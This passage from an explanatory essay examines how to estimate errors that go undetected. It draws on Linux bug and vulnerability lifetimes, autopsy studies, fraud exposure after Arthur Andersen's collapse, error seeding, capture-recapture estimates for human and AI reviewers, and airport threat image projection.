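A slowdown in growth can create a false alarm. Suppose the number of errors entering the firm's work has doubled every year for a long time and then levels off, while the detection rate h stays at 0.5. The average latency of newly found errors rises from 10 months to 12 after one year, 15 after two and about 20 after five. The rise in the first two years is larger than the eventual rise from halving the detection rate while growth continues.

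An analyst who knows r can calculate h by dividing 1 by the observed mean in years and subtracting r. But the result is sensitive to mistakes in r. An observed mean of 10 months implies a true mean of 20 months if errors grow by 82 percent a year, 24 months if they double every year, and 30 months if they grow by 123 percent. The firm knows how fast its output is growing, but the number of errors may grow faster or slower.

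### Counting backwards from discovery

Another solution is to reverse time and count back from discovery. Statisticians were already using this idea in the 1970s and developed it further in the 1980s to study AIDS. Researchers wanted to know how long the disease took to develop in patients who had caught HIV from blood transfusions. Nobody knew how many people had caught the virus this way, and the data covered only those who had already developed AIDS, whose transfusion dates researchers could look up afterwards. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) solved part of the problem by counting back from the diagnosis. *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1989) analysed similar data and showed which quantities it could not determine.

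The method resembles the Kaplan-Meier calculation but starts with the longest latency. In the firm's log at the end of 2024, that is three years:

1. Of the 875 errors from 2022 found within three years, 125 were found in the third year, so 6/7 were found within two years.
2. Of the 1,500 errors from 2022 and 2023 found within two years, 500 were found in the second year, so 2/3 were found within one year.
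3. Multiplying 6/7 by 2/3 gives 4/7, so an estimated 57 percent of the errors found within three years are found in the first.

In general,

F(t) = (1 − Dₜ₊₁/Mₜ₊₁) × (1 − Dₜ₊₂/Mₜ₊₂) × … × (1 − Dₘ/Mₘ)

F(t) is the estimated share of errors found by age t, out of all those found by age m, the greatest age in the log. For each age j, D is the number of errors found at age j, and M is the number found at age j or earlier. Both counts include only cohorts that have reached age j.

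The fractions 6/7 and 2/3 are the reciprocals of the chain-ladder factors 875/750 and 1,500/1,000. *Replicating and extending chain-ladder via an age-period-cohort structure on the claim development* (2023) likewise treats the insurers' method as a way to correct right truncation by reversing time.

The true share of errors found in the first year is 50 percent, but the estimate is 57 percent because it leaves out errors that take more than three years to find. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) explain in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* that the data determine the distribution only up to an unknown constant, the share of cases short enough to be observed. If the firm learned from another source that people find 87.5 percent of all errors within three years, it could multiply 57 percent by 0.875 to get 50 percent. Without that information,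 the estimate would be the same even if another 10,000 errors entered every year and nobody ever found them.

A smooth curve fitted to the observed delays can give estimates for longer ones, but these are extrapolations. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, for example, assumes a mathematical form for the delay and adjusts for the fact that a reaction can be in the data only if it happened before the analysis. Seaman and colleagues warn that a curve can fit every observed delay perfectly and still be wrong about longer ones. They also point out that the longest delay in the data depends only on the oldest cohort. If that cohort is small, a few chance discoveries can distort the whole estimate, so it is better to stop at a shorter delay with more cases.

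Truncation also makes groups look more alike than they are. The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to a statistical software package, uses the transfusion data to compare how quickly younger and older patients developed AIDS. The data cover at most 3.5 years after infection, but the disease can take longer to appear. If it never took longer, patients aged 59 or under developed AIDS at about 3.2 times the rate of older patients. If 55 percent of the older patients' cases took longer, the ratio would be 7.7. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the data cannot show which assumption is right.

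The same applies to a comparison of two AI systems. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) provides methods for comparing groups, but a firm that uses them should try several assumptions about the share of errors nobody has found. In the example, the estimated share found in the first year is 57 percent if people find every error within three years, 50 percent if they miss one in eight, and 29 percent if they miss half.

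### How much faster do developers find Linux bugs?

Data from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, illustrate these problems. Developers who fix a kernel bug are expected to add a "Fixes" tag naming the earlier change that caused it. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) used these tags to trace 125,183 bugs, which lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years. These figures run until somebody wrote a fix, so they include some repair time.

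| Year of entry | Bugs found so far | Average lifetime | Found within a year | Time available for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 9.9 years | 0% | 15–16 years |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 3.9 years | 31% | 11–12 years |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 1.7 years | 54% | 7–8 years |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 0.8 years | 69% | 3–4 years |

(Qu collected the data in January 2026, which determines the last column.)

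Qu notes that the falling averages are misleading, because a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years. Qu still thinks the rise in the share of bugs found within a year is real progress, probably due to better automatic testing and more reviewers, but much of that rise is likely an artefact too.

The 0 percent for 2010 reflects how developers recorded fixes. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, traces the current form of the tag to October 2013. Any 2010 bug fixed within a year was fixed by the end of 2011, before this form of the tag existed. Only bugs that lasted nearly three years or more could normally enter the data, so the figure would be about 0 percent however good the checking was. The 9.9-year average is too high for the same reason.

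The 31 percent for 2014 is probably too low. In the first kernel release with the new tag, only two fixes used it to identify bugs from earlier releases, compared with 2,112 in a release from 2022. While developers were still adopting the tag, fixes made soon after a bug was introduced were less likely to have one than fixes made years later. If developers had tagged half of the fixes in the first year and all the later ones, the true share for 2014 would be 47 percent.

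The 2022 figure is probably too high, because it is a share of only the bugs found so far. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that the 2018 bugs found within a year took four months on average, those found between one year and three and a half years took two years, and the rest took five years. For the overall average to be 1.7 years, about 20 percent of the bugs must be in the last group. None of these would have been found when the 2018 cohort was as old as the 2022 cohort was in January 2026. Without them, the share found within a year is 54 out of 80, or 68 percent, almost the same as the 69 percent for 2022.

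The three averages in this calculation are guesses, but other plausible values also give results in the mid to high sixties. Truncation could therefore explain most of the rise between 2018 and 2022. A fairer comparison would include only the bugs in each cohort that were found within three years of entry, and would start after most developers had adopted the tag.

The number of bugs found in their first year does not depend on later discoveries. It rose from about 6,100 for the 2018 cohort to about 7,700 for the 2022 cohort. Developers may have been finding bugs faster, but the newer code may have contained more bugs, or developers may have tagged more of their fixes. Only about 28 percent of the kernel changes that mention a fix have a proper tag, so a modest change in tagging could change the count substantially.

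Qu's average bug lifetime was 2.1 years over the full history, but 2.8 years for fixes made in 2025 alone. Qu thinks a backlog of very old bugs biased the 2025 figure upward, but the full-history figure is biased downward because the records begin in April 2005. A bug fixed in 2010 could have a recorded lifetime of at most five years, compared with about twenty for one fixed in 2025. The longest recorded lifetime, 20.7 years, is about the maximum possible. Corbet counted 355 fixes for code that was already in the kernel when the records began, so some bugs are older than their recorded dates.

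### Why security flaws seem to last longer

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, found the opposite trend in 5,914 publicly listed security flaws from 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The flaws lasted about four years on average, and when they were grouped by the year of the fix, the average rose by 43 days each year.

Most of the entry dates are estimates based on the history of the lines around each fix. On 1,171 flaws with known origins, the resulting latency estimates were 117 days too long on average, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days. This makes the method unsuitable for dating a single flaw, but it can give a reasonable average for a large group. For Linux flaws with known origins, latency trended upward by 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020, close to the 163 days a year calculated from the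 estimated dates.

Qu's averages, grouped by year of entry, fall over time, while the other study's averages, grouped by year of fix, rise. The same two trends appeared at the firm whose checking never changed. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and neither trend shows whether people got better or worse at finding errors.

Alexopoulos and colleagues consider two explanations for the rise. The optimistic one is that developers are adding fewer new flaws, so more of the flaws being found are old. The pessimistic one is that developers are adding flaws as fast as ever while the code, and the flaws in it, get older. The researchers favour the second because the lifetimes kept roughly the same exponential distribution over the years, and they would expect a drop in new flaws to change its shape.

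Slower growth in new flaws could also explain the rise in average lifetime, but they did not test this. If the detection rate is constant, lifetimes are exponentially distributed at any steady growth rate, so the shape of the distribution cannot rule this out. If the detection rate stayed at 0.2 a year while annual growth in new flaws slowed from about 10 percent to 3 percent, the average lifetime would eventually rise from 3.3 to 4.3 years, an increase about as large as the observed trend adds in nine years.

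The age of the code also complicates comparisons between projects. Flaws lasted about two years on average in Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, and about seven in OpenSSL, an encryption library. Alexopoulos and colleagues advise against ranking projects on such figures, because flaw lifetimes closely follow the average age of the code. They suggest comparing flaw lifetimes with code age instead. In some projects, including Chromium, code age was rising faster than flaw lifetimes, which they take as a possible sign that the older code is maturing. It could also mean that fewer people are looking for flaws in old code, though they think this is less likely.

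Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for the effect of better checking. They expected fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, to uncover many old flaws at first and then catch new ones quickly, so that average lifetimes would rise and then fall. They found no such pattern for memory-related flaws in Linux. One possible reason is that new fuzzing techniques keep reaching flaws that earlier ones missed. A fuzzer called syzkaller found two of the five longest-lived flaws with known origins, both of which had been in Linux's USB drivers for more than 13 years.

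## Re-examining finished work: autopsies and replaced auditors

Syzkaller found its 13-year-old flaws by testing code that was already in use. This is *re-examination*, a second, deeper look at finished work, whether or not anyone has complained. Hospitals have long checked their diagnoses this way with autopsies, and when the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, new auditors gave the accounts of hundreds of American companies a similar check.

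### Missed diagnoses

An autopsy, the examination of a body after death, lets pathologists compare their findings with the diagnosis doctors made while the patient was alive. Researchers call a missed diagnosis a major error if it involved the main underlying disease or the immediate cause of death, and a class I error if a timely diagnosis might also have changed the outcome. Some of these missed diagnoses are not really mistakes, because a disease can cause unusual symptoms or escape the best available tests.

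Shojania and Burton's *The Vanishing Nonforensic Autopsy* describes a classic study of 100 autopsies from each of three decades at a Boston teaching hospital. About 10 percent revealed a class I error in every decade, so better tests appeared to have made no difference. Doctors have generally attributed such results to selection. They argue that they request autopsies for the most puzzling deaths, so the error rate among autopsies can stay high even when diagnosis improves.

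A hypothetical hospital shows how this could happen. Of the 1,000 patients who die there in 1980, doctors miss a major diagnosis in 200. Pathologists examine 400 bodies and find 100 of these errors. In 2000, doctors miss 120, but pathologists examine 60 bodies, mostly from puzzling cases, and find 15. The error rate per autopsy is 25 percent in both years, even though missed diagnoses fall by 40 percent. The number of recorded errors falls by 85 percent, which overstates the improvement.

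In *Autopsy Revelation*, Shojania (2004) describes how he and his colleagues dealt with selection in a review of 53 published autopsy series from a 40-year period. The median rate of major errors was 23.5 percent, with individual series ranging from 4.1 to 49.8 percent. The median for class I errors was 9.0 percent, with a range from 0 to 20.7 percent.

The reviewers used the share of deaths autopsied as a measure of selection. If pathologists examine everyone who dies, there is no selection, but if they examine very few, doctors may be choosing only the most doubtful cases. The reviewers used a statistical model to compare error rates over time, holding constant the autopsy rate, the country and the mix of patients. After this adjustment, major errors fell by 19.4 percent per decade and class I errors by 33.4 percent. Shojania's 2004 article gives 28 percent for major errors. Diagnosis probably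 did improve, although the margins of error are wide, from 1.8 to 33.8 percent for major errors.

### Can doctors pick the cases that hold surprises?

The same model estimated that a typical American hospital would find a major error in 8.4 percent of autopsies if it examined every death, and in 24.4 percent if it examined only 5 percent of deaths. For class I errors, the estimates were 4.1 and 6.7 percent.

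In a hospital with 1,000 deaths, 84 would therefore involve a major error. Fifty autopsies chosen by doctors would find about 12 of these errors, whereas 50 chosen at random would find about 4. On these figures, doctors' choices reveal nearly three times as many major errors as random selection, but leave about 72 undiscovered. For class I errors, the ratio is only about 1.6. The estimates for full coverage are extrapolations, since few hospitals autopsy every patient who dies.

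Intensive care units show a similar pattern. In *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, Shojania, Burton and colleagues compare three studies of important missed diagnoses. A British unit that autopsied 8 percent of patients who died found such errors in 39 percent of autopsies, a French unit that autopsied 53 percent found them in 32 percent, and a Belgian unit that autopsied 93 percent found them in 26 percent. If the selection of cases for autopsy were the main explanation for these error rates, the Belgian figure should have been much lower. They also cite several studies in which doctors had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would reveal a surprise.

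The doctors are therefore partly right about selection, but their selection is too weak to justify skipping the other cases. Shojania and Burton call the usual practice "arbitrary sampling", because doctors' choices also depend on how well they know the family and on the patient's background.

Age has a particularly large effect on autopsy rates. *Autopsies in the United States in 2020* (Hoyert, 2023) reports that 62.6 percent of deaths at ages 15 to 24 led to an autopsy, compared with 0.6 percent at 85 and over. Many of the younger people died from accidents, suicide or homicide, which officials investigate for legal reasons. But older patients can be harder to diagnose. Shojania and colleagues note that the classic signs of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, are less common in patients over 70. Doctors are therefore more likely to miss the disease in an age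 group that pathologists seldom autopsy.

### The decline of the autopsy

Hoyert reports that the share of American deaths followed by an autopsy fell from 19.1 percent in 1972 to 7.4 percent in 2020. Autopsies after deaths from disease, which check doctors' diagnoses, declined even more steeply. These deaths accounted for 79 percent of autopsies in 1972 but only 37 percent in 2020, when most autopsies followed accidents, violence and other external causes. About 17 percent of deaths from disease must have led to an autopsy in 1972, compared with about 3 percent in 2020.

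Even the record of the decline in autopsies is incomplete. For budget reasons, the national data from 1995 to 2002 did not include whether an autopsy had taken place, and some states did not resume reporting it until years later.

Other countries have seen larger falls. In Japan, hospitals that report their autopsies examined about half of the patients who died there in 1967 but only 1.8 percent in 2023 (Uozaki, Kikuchi and Watanabe, 2025, *Trends in Pathological Autopsy in Japan From 1958 to 2023*). In the United Kingdom, hospitals performed autopsies with the family's consent after only 0.7 percent of adult hospital deaths in 2013, and about a quarter of NHS trusts performed none (Nicholls, *UK hospitals conduct few post mortems*).

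*Closing the gap* (Partida Contreras, Darcy and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures, from a Texas teaching hospital where the autopsy rate fell from 3.9 percent of inpatient deaths in 2019 to 0.57 percent in 2025. Families were still willing. The hospital obtained 27 consents and performed 14 autopsies in 2019, but in 2025 it obtained 48 and performed only 4. Partida Contreras and colleagues emphasise poor paperwork, since 56 of the 140 consent forms from 2023 to 2025 were incomplete or wrong about whether an autopsy was appropriate. This can explain only part of the fall, because the hospital performed just 18 autopsies in those years despite having 84 sound forms.

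Autopsy rates have declined for several reasons. Hoyert notes that the accreditor of American hospitals dropped its requirement for a 20 to 25 percent autopsy rate in 1971. Shojania and Burton add that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, stopped paying for autopsies directly in 1986. Many doctors also believe that modern tests have made autopsies unnecessary. A Dutch study cited in *Cause of death and the autopsy rate in an elderly population* suggests that a key reason for not requesting one is the assumption that the cause of death is already known. The decline then reinforces itself, because doctors who never receive a surprising result have little reason to doubt their diagnoses.

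England and Wales have introduced a broader but less thorough check. In 2025, for the first time, senior doctors called medical examiners reviewed every death that coroners did not investigate. They identified 36,302 deaths for further review, according to NHS England's *National Medical Examiner’s report for 2025*. Coroners ordered 75,900 post-mortems that year, 7 percent fewer than in 2024, according to *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026). A medical examiner can cover far more deaths than a pathologist and does not rely on the treating doctor to choose them. But a review without an autopsy will probably miss a disease that left no trace in the patient's records. Scans and needle biopsies of the body fall between the two. Shojania and Burton judged in 2008 that families might accept them more readily than an autopsy, but that they were less accurate.

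### How too few autopsies make diagnosis look accurate

Diagnostic sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease who are diagnosed while alive. Like defect removal efficiency in software, it looks better when fewer misses are found later, and for many diseases the number found depends on how many patients who die have an autopsy. Shojania and colleagues estimated the size of this effect. One of their examples is a study of aortic dissection in which doctors had diagnosed 77 cases in living patients and pathologists found another 6 at autopsy, for an apparent sensitivity of 77 out of 83, or 93 percent.

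The correction has three steps:

1. The hospital performed autopsies on 14 percent of its dead. If these had been a random sample, 6 cases found would imply about 43 missed cases in all (6 divided by 0.14).
2. They were not a random sample. The model from the earlier review predicts major errors in 26 percent of autopsies at a hospital with a 14 percent autopsy rate, but in only 10 percent if the hospital examined everyone. The 43 cases therefore have to be multiplied by 10/26, which gives about 16.
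3. The corrected sensitivity is 77 divided by the sum of 77 and 16, or about 82 percent.

The share of cases missed is therefore about 18 percent instead of 7. Ten of the 16 missed cases left no record.

The correction lowered sensitivity from 97 to 91 percent for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and from 96 to 83 percent for active tuberculosis. The stated range for tuberculosis is 42 to 91 percent, but the 42 seems to be a slip. It is given for an autopsy rate of 3 percent, yet it matches the result without the correction for selection, and the same paper elsewhere gives 68 percent for that rate. With either figure, the estimate becomes very unstable when autopsies are rare. Shojania and colleagues conclude that autopsy rates below 10 percent do not allow a reliable assessment of diagnosis.

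Their method relies on the strong assumption that the relationship between autopsy rates and errors in general also holds for each disease. Most of their other choices make doctors look better. They treated every diagnosis made before death as correct, however late it came, and ignored patients who died after leaving the hospital's care.

Trends are hard to follow with few autopsies, as recent studies of single hospitals show. At one hospital described in *Pulmonary tumor embolism*, the most serious class of error appeared in 10 of 76 autopsies in 1999 and 8 of 116 in 2019. The rate fell by almost half, from 13.2 to 6.9 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate barely changed, from 23.7 to 22.4 percent, when errors that would not have changed the outcome were included. Another university hospital found major discrepancies in 47 of 82 cases, or 57 percent, according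 to *Concordance between clinical diagnoses and autopsies anatomopathological findings*. Most of these patients had died unattended or after a cardiac arrest, so the figure does not show how often the hospital's doctors misdiagnose patients in general.

### When hundreds of companies had to change auditors

Company accounts raise the same question as hospital diagnoses, but investors cannot order a second audit of every company. Something close to that happened after the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The companies Andersen had audited, about a fifth of large listed American companies, all needed new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems Andersen might have missed. Journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices were also looking.

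*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this episode to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because this misconduct began before the scandal broke, the new scrutiny could not have deterred it.

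As with retracted papers, the share of companies exposed is the share at fault multiplied by the share of those that people catch. Dyck and colleagues assume that fraud was equally common at former Andersen clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients caught every fraud there. Dividing the exposure rate at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients then cancels out how common fraud was and gives the share of frauds that people catch in normal times.

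They applied this to four kinds of misconduct. The counts for each group below follow from their published totals and ratios.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Share normally caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed through an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Alleged securities fraud, from shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
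| SEC enforcement cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Their best estimate combines the first two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. It gives a detection likelihood of 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means about two frauds in three stay hidden. But 168 of the 189 cases behind this estimate are restatements, which need not involve intent to deceive, so the result is stronger evidence about serious accounting errors than about fraud.

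### Which way the assumptions bias the result

If Andersen's clients had been more prone to fraud than other companies, some of the difference in exposure would reflect their conduct, and the true detection likelihood would be higher than one third. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were significantly worse. The clients' restatement rate was slightly higher, at 16.4 percent against 13.7 percent. If that gap reflected a real difference in behaviour, the detection likelihood estimated from restatements would rise from 34 percent to about 40 percent.

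The second assumption almost certainly fails to some extent, which biases the result in the opposite direction. If the new scrutiny caught only 80 percent of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the true detection likelihood would be about 27 percent instead of 33. One reason to expect missed frauds is that about a quarter of the clients followed their audit partner to a new firm.

Scrutiny of other companies probably also increased after Enron and the later scandal at WorldCom. If so, their exposure rate was higher than in normal times, and the normal likelihood of detection is lower than the estimate. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues regard one third as an upper bound.

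The study's timing makes that less certain. It includes only misconduct still hidden at the end of November 2001, which leaves out cases that were caught quickly, and it gives other companies only about two years to be found out. Both choices make the estimate lower than the share of all frauds that are eventually caught. A more cautious reading is that one third of the frauds still hidden at that point would be caught within about two years.

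Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006 and found no statistically significant difference between former Andersen clients and other companies. If the new auditors had only found problems sooner that would have surfaced anyway, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer cases in those later years. Dyck and colleagues take this as a sign that the scrutiny exposed misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The result also suggests that Andersen's clients were not unusually dishonest.

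The episode has one clear advantage over autopsies as evidence, because nobody chose which companies to re-examine. Every Andersen client had to change auditors, whether or not anybody suspected its accounts.

### Fewer second looks, fewer recorded errors

Suppose the consultancy delivers 1,000 AI-drafted reports in a year, and customers find errors in 20 of them. An expert then rechecks 100 of the reports, chosen at random, and finds errors in 8, including 2 that customers had already reported. This suggests that about 80 of the 1,000 reports are faulty and that customers found a quarter of them. With only 8 faulty reports in the sample, the true total could plausibly be from about 35 to 150, but the consultancy could not have estimated it from the 20 complaints alone.

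The firm's log now lists 26 faulty reports, 20 from customers and 6 from the recheck. The next year, the reports are just as faulty and customers find just as many errors, but the firm rechecks only 20 reports to save money. The expert finds about one new faulty report, so the year's total falls to 21. A manager might conclude that quality had improved by a fifth and cut the rechecks further. Rechecking fewer reports lowers the number of recorded errors even if the reports are no better.

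The firm can avoid this by publishing the number of reports rechecked and the share found faulty, separately from complaints. It can also recheck reports that look suspicious, which should find more errors per hour of work, but it needs to keep those results out of the estimate for the random sample. The second checker should be independent of the first. If an AI model helped review the original reports, the same model could miss the same errors in the recheck, much as an audit partner who moved with a client might have been reluctant to question earlier work.

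## Planting known errors to measure what reviewers miss

An expert who rechecks finished reports finds only the errors they can recognise. Planting errors avoids this limit, because whoever planted them knows where they are. The *miss rate*, the share of errors in reviewed work that the review does not find, can then be found by counting. Software engineers call this method error seeding or bebugging.

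At the consultancy, it could work like this:

1. An editor who does not review reports chooses which types of error to plant, using the firm's log of real ones.
2. The editor puts the errors into copies of draft reports and records the location, original text, wrong text and severity of each.
3. Reviewers check these drafts among their ordinary work. They know that the firm plants errors, but not when or where.
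4. The editor notes which planted errors each reviewer found and when, and counts the real errors found in the same drafts.
5. Before handover, the editor removes the remaining planted errors, and a second person compares the report with the original.

A reviewer should get credit for finding a planted error only if they recognise what is wrong, not if they mark the right paragraph for some other reason. The firm has to remove planted errors before the customer receives the report, so this method tests only the checks before handover. It can't measure how long a false growth figure would go unnoticed after that.

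### Mills's estimate

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the calculation in 1972, according to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*. Suppose the editor plants 50 errors, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 80 real ones. They have found 80 percent of the planted errors. If they found real errors at the same rate, the 80 are 80 percent of the total, so the drafts contained about 100 real errors and the reviewers missed 20. In general,

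N = n × S / s

where N is the estimated number of real errors, n is the number of real errors found, S is the number of errors planted and s is the number of planted errors found.

The formula works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the 80 real errors that reviewers found were only half of the total, there were 160 and they missed 80.

| Share of real errors that reviewers find | Real errors in the drafts | Real errors missed |
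|---|---|---|
| 80% (as for planted errors) | 100 | 20 |
| 65% | 123 | 43 |
| 50% | 160 | 80 |
| 40% | 200 | 120 |

In every row, the reviewers find 40 planted errors and 80 real ones, so the firm cannot tell from these results which row is true.

Chance also affects the estimate, though less. Reviewers who find 40 of 50 planted errors could have a true detection rate of anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent, which puts the number of missed errors between 10 and 39. If they find 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 14 and 28 missed errors. Measuring a change from one year to the next takes more planted errors than measuring a single level. Planting more errors doesn't reduce the bias in the table, so 200 errors that are too easy to find would still give a wrong estimate, only a more precise one.

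### Making planted errors resemble real ones

In mutation testing, programmers plant errors automatically by making small changes to a program, then count how many its tests detect. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra et al., 2026) gave people programs with similar changes. In an introductory course at the University of Auckland, 917 students wrote prompts for an AI model that produced short programs. If a program failed its tests, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the model added a bug, such as a loop that ran one step too far, and the student received the first altered version that ran but failed the tests.

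When their first program had a planted bug, students solved the problem at their next attempt 90 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for natural bugs. Among those who edited the code themselves, the median change was 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones. The platform showed students which tests had failed, so the study measured how often they fixed bugs, not how often they noticed them. The planted bugs were also bound to be simpler, because the programs were otherwise correct, while natural bugs often came from misunderstanding the task. A firm that plants small slips in good work would create the same difference between planted and real errors. If its reviewers noticed errors at these two rates, they would find 51 of 100 real errors, and Mills's formula would give an estimated total of 57.

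The type of error can matter even more. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI models reviewed short functions with one planted bug each. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model family and how much the reviewer had to know about industry conventions. One bug divided insurance premiums by a fixed 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number of days. Each experiment had only five functions, so the percentages are crude, but the firm would get a very different miss rate from arithmetic slips than from broken conventions. It is also easy to forget to plant omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent.

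The firm's own escapes, adapted to new reports, are probably the best models for planted errors, since they have already got past a reviewer. Errors caught at first review are too easy as a group, and planting only those would make the reviewers look better than they are. For code, the planted bug should pass the automatic checks, because programmers often missed bugs of that kind in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Even a careful set of planted errors will tend to give a miss rate that is too low, because it can't include types of error that no one has ever recognised.

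Planting many errors in one document saves time, but it could make an AI reviewer look much worse than it is in ordinary use. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of security flaws in C files with one flaw, but only 39 percent in files with nine.

### Capture-recapture

A related method needs no planted errors. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In review, the errors one reviewer finds serve as the marked animals, and the errors a second reviewer finds serve as the second catch.

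Suppose two reviewers check the same work separately. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer has found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60 percent. If the second reviewer finds 60 percent of all errors, the 24 are 60 percent of 40. Together the two have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about 4 are still unfound. In general,

estimated total = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds / finds in common

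*Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI systems, calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and also gives Chapman's correction, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. The correction changes 40 to 39.8 here, and it gives an estimate even when the reviewers found no errors in common. The guide applies it to a case where one reviewer found nothing and ChatGPT found 12 errors, and gets a total of 12. This isn't evidence that ChatGPT found everything, because the corrected formula always returns the other reviewer's count when one reviewer finds nothing.

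A company may be able to estimate how many errors it has missed from those already found, without planting any. In an example from Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, people inside and outside a company each find 20 bugs, 4 of them the same. The outsiders have found 20 percent of the insiders' bugs. If they have also found 20 percent of all bugs, there are 100 in total, 64 of them unfound. To do this with an error log, the consultancy would have to record repeat reports of the same error. It would also have to leave out errors that it corrected before outsiders could see them.

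### When reviewers share blind spots

Capture-recapture assumes that the reviewers are independent, so that an error found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is rarely true, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. Suppose that a piece of work contains 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and that each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy error and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer finds about 50 errors, with 41 in common, and the formula gives an estimated total of 61. The reviewers have found 59 between them, so the estimate implies that 2 errors remain instead of the actual 41.

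The results in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) can be used to test the formula because the true number of errors was known. The study used 30 pieces of AI-generated work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with five planted errors in each, 150 in total. Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the work, reviewed it in new sessions and found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4, from a different company, found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. If the two reviewers had been independent, they would have had about 24 in common. The formula (56 × 64 / 35) therefore gives a total of 102 instead of 150, and estimates that both reviewers missed 17 errors when they had missed 65.

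Two reviews by the same model do worse. The best pair of Claude's reviews found 64 different errors, which gives an estimated total of 71 or 77, depending on which two of its three rounds made up the pair. Either estimate is about half the true number. A firm that used one model twice could conclude that it had found nearly all the errors.

These numbers need some caution because Song's paper is a single-author preprint and a program decided which findings matched which planted errors. A matching line number was enough for credit, even if the reviewer had complained about something else. The work was in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English, which may have reduced the number of matches Claude got. The direction of the result still fits other evidence. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got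 a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike.

Reviewers who look for different things cause the opposite bias. If one checks figures and the other checks wording, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. This could happen when a person and an AI system review the same code, since *PROBE* (2026) reports that AI coding agents find different bugs from those that a project's maintainers fix. If one reviewer found 30 errors and the other found 24, with only 6 in common, the formula would give a total of 120.

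### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have the largest routine programme of planted errors. Security officers examine X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. An officer who spots it learns immediately that it was planted. The system records the share of planted images each officer detects, and under European Union rules, officers whose share is too low must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

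Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. Officers there normally detected 88 percent of the fictional threats. The raters judged that 34 percent of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for images of loose items in trays and 8 percent for images of bags.

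Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, since raters found two thirds of the images realistic. That is reasonable for keeping officers alert, but less so for measurement, because an officer who has learned to notice a badly placed image may score well without being good at finding real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners, compared with 12 percent for the fictional threats. The two figures come from different airports and different kinds of test, so the gap between them does not measure the bias. Still, detecting 88 percent of fictional threats does not guarantee a similar rate for real ones.

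### Rare errors are easier to miss

Fictional threats also serve to make threats less rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people who search images for a target miss it far more often when it seldom appears, and later experiments have repeated the finding many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent, although the targets are no harder to see.

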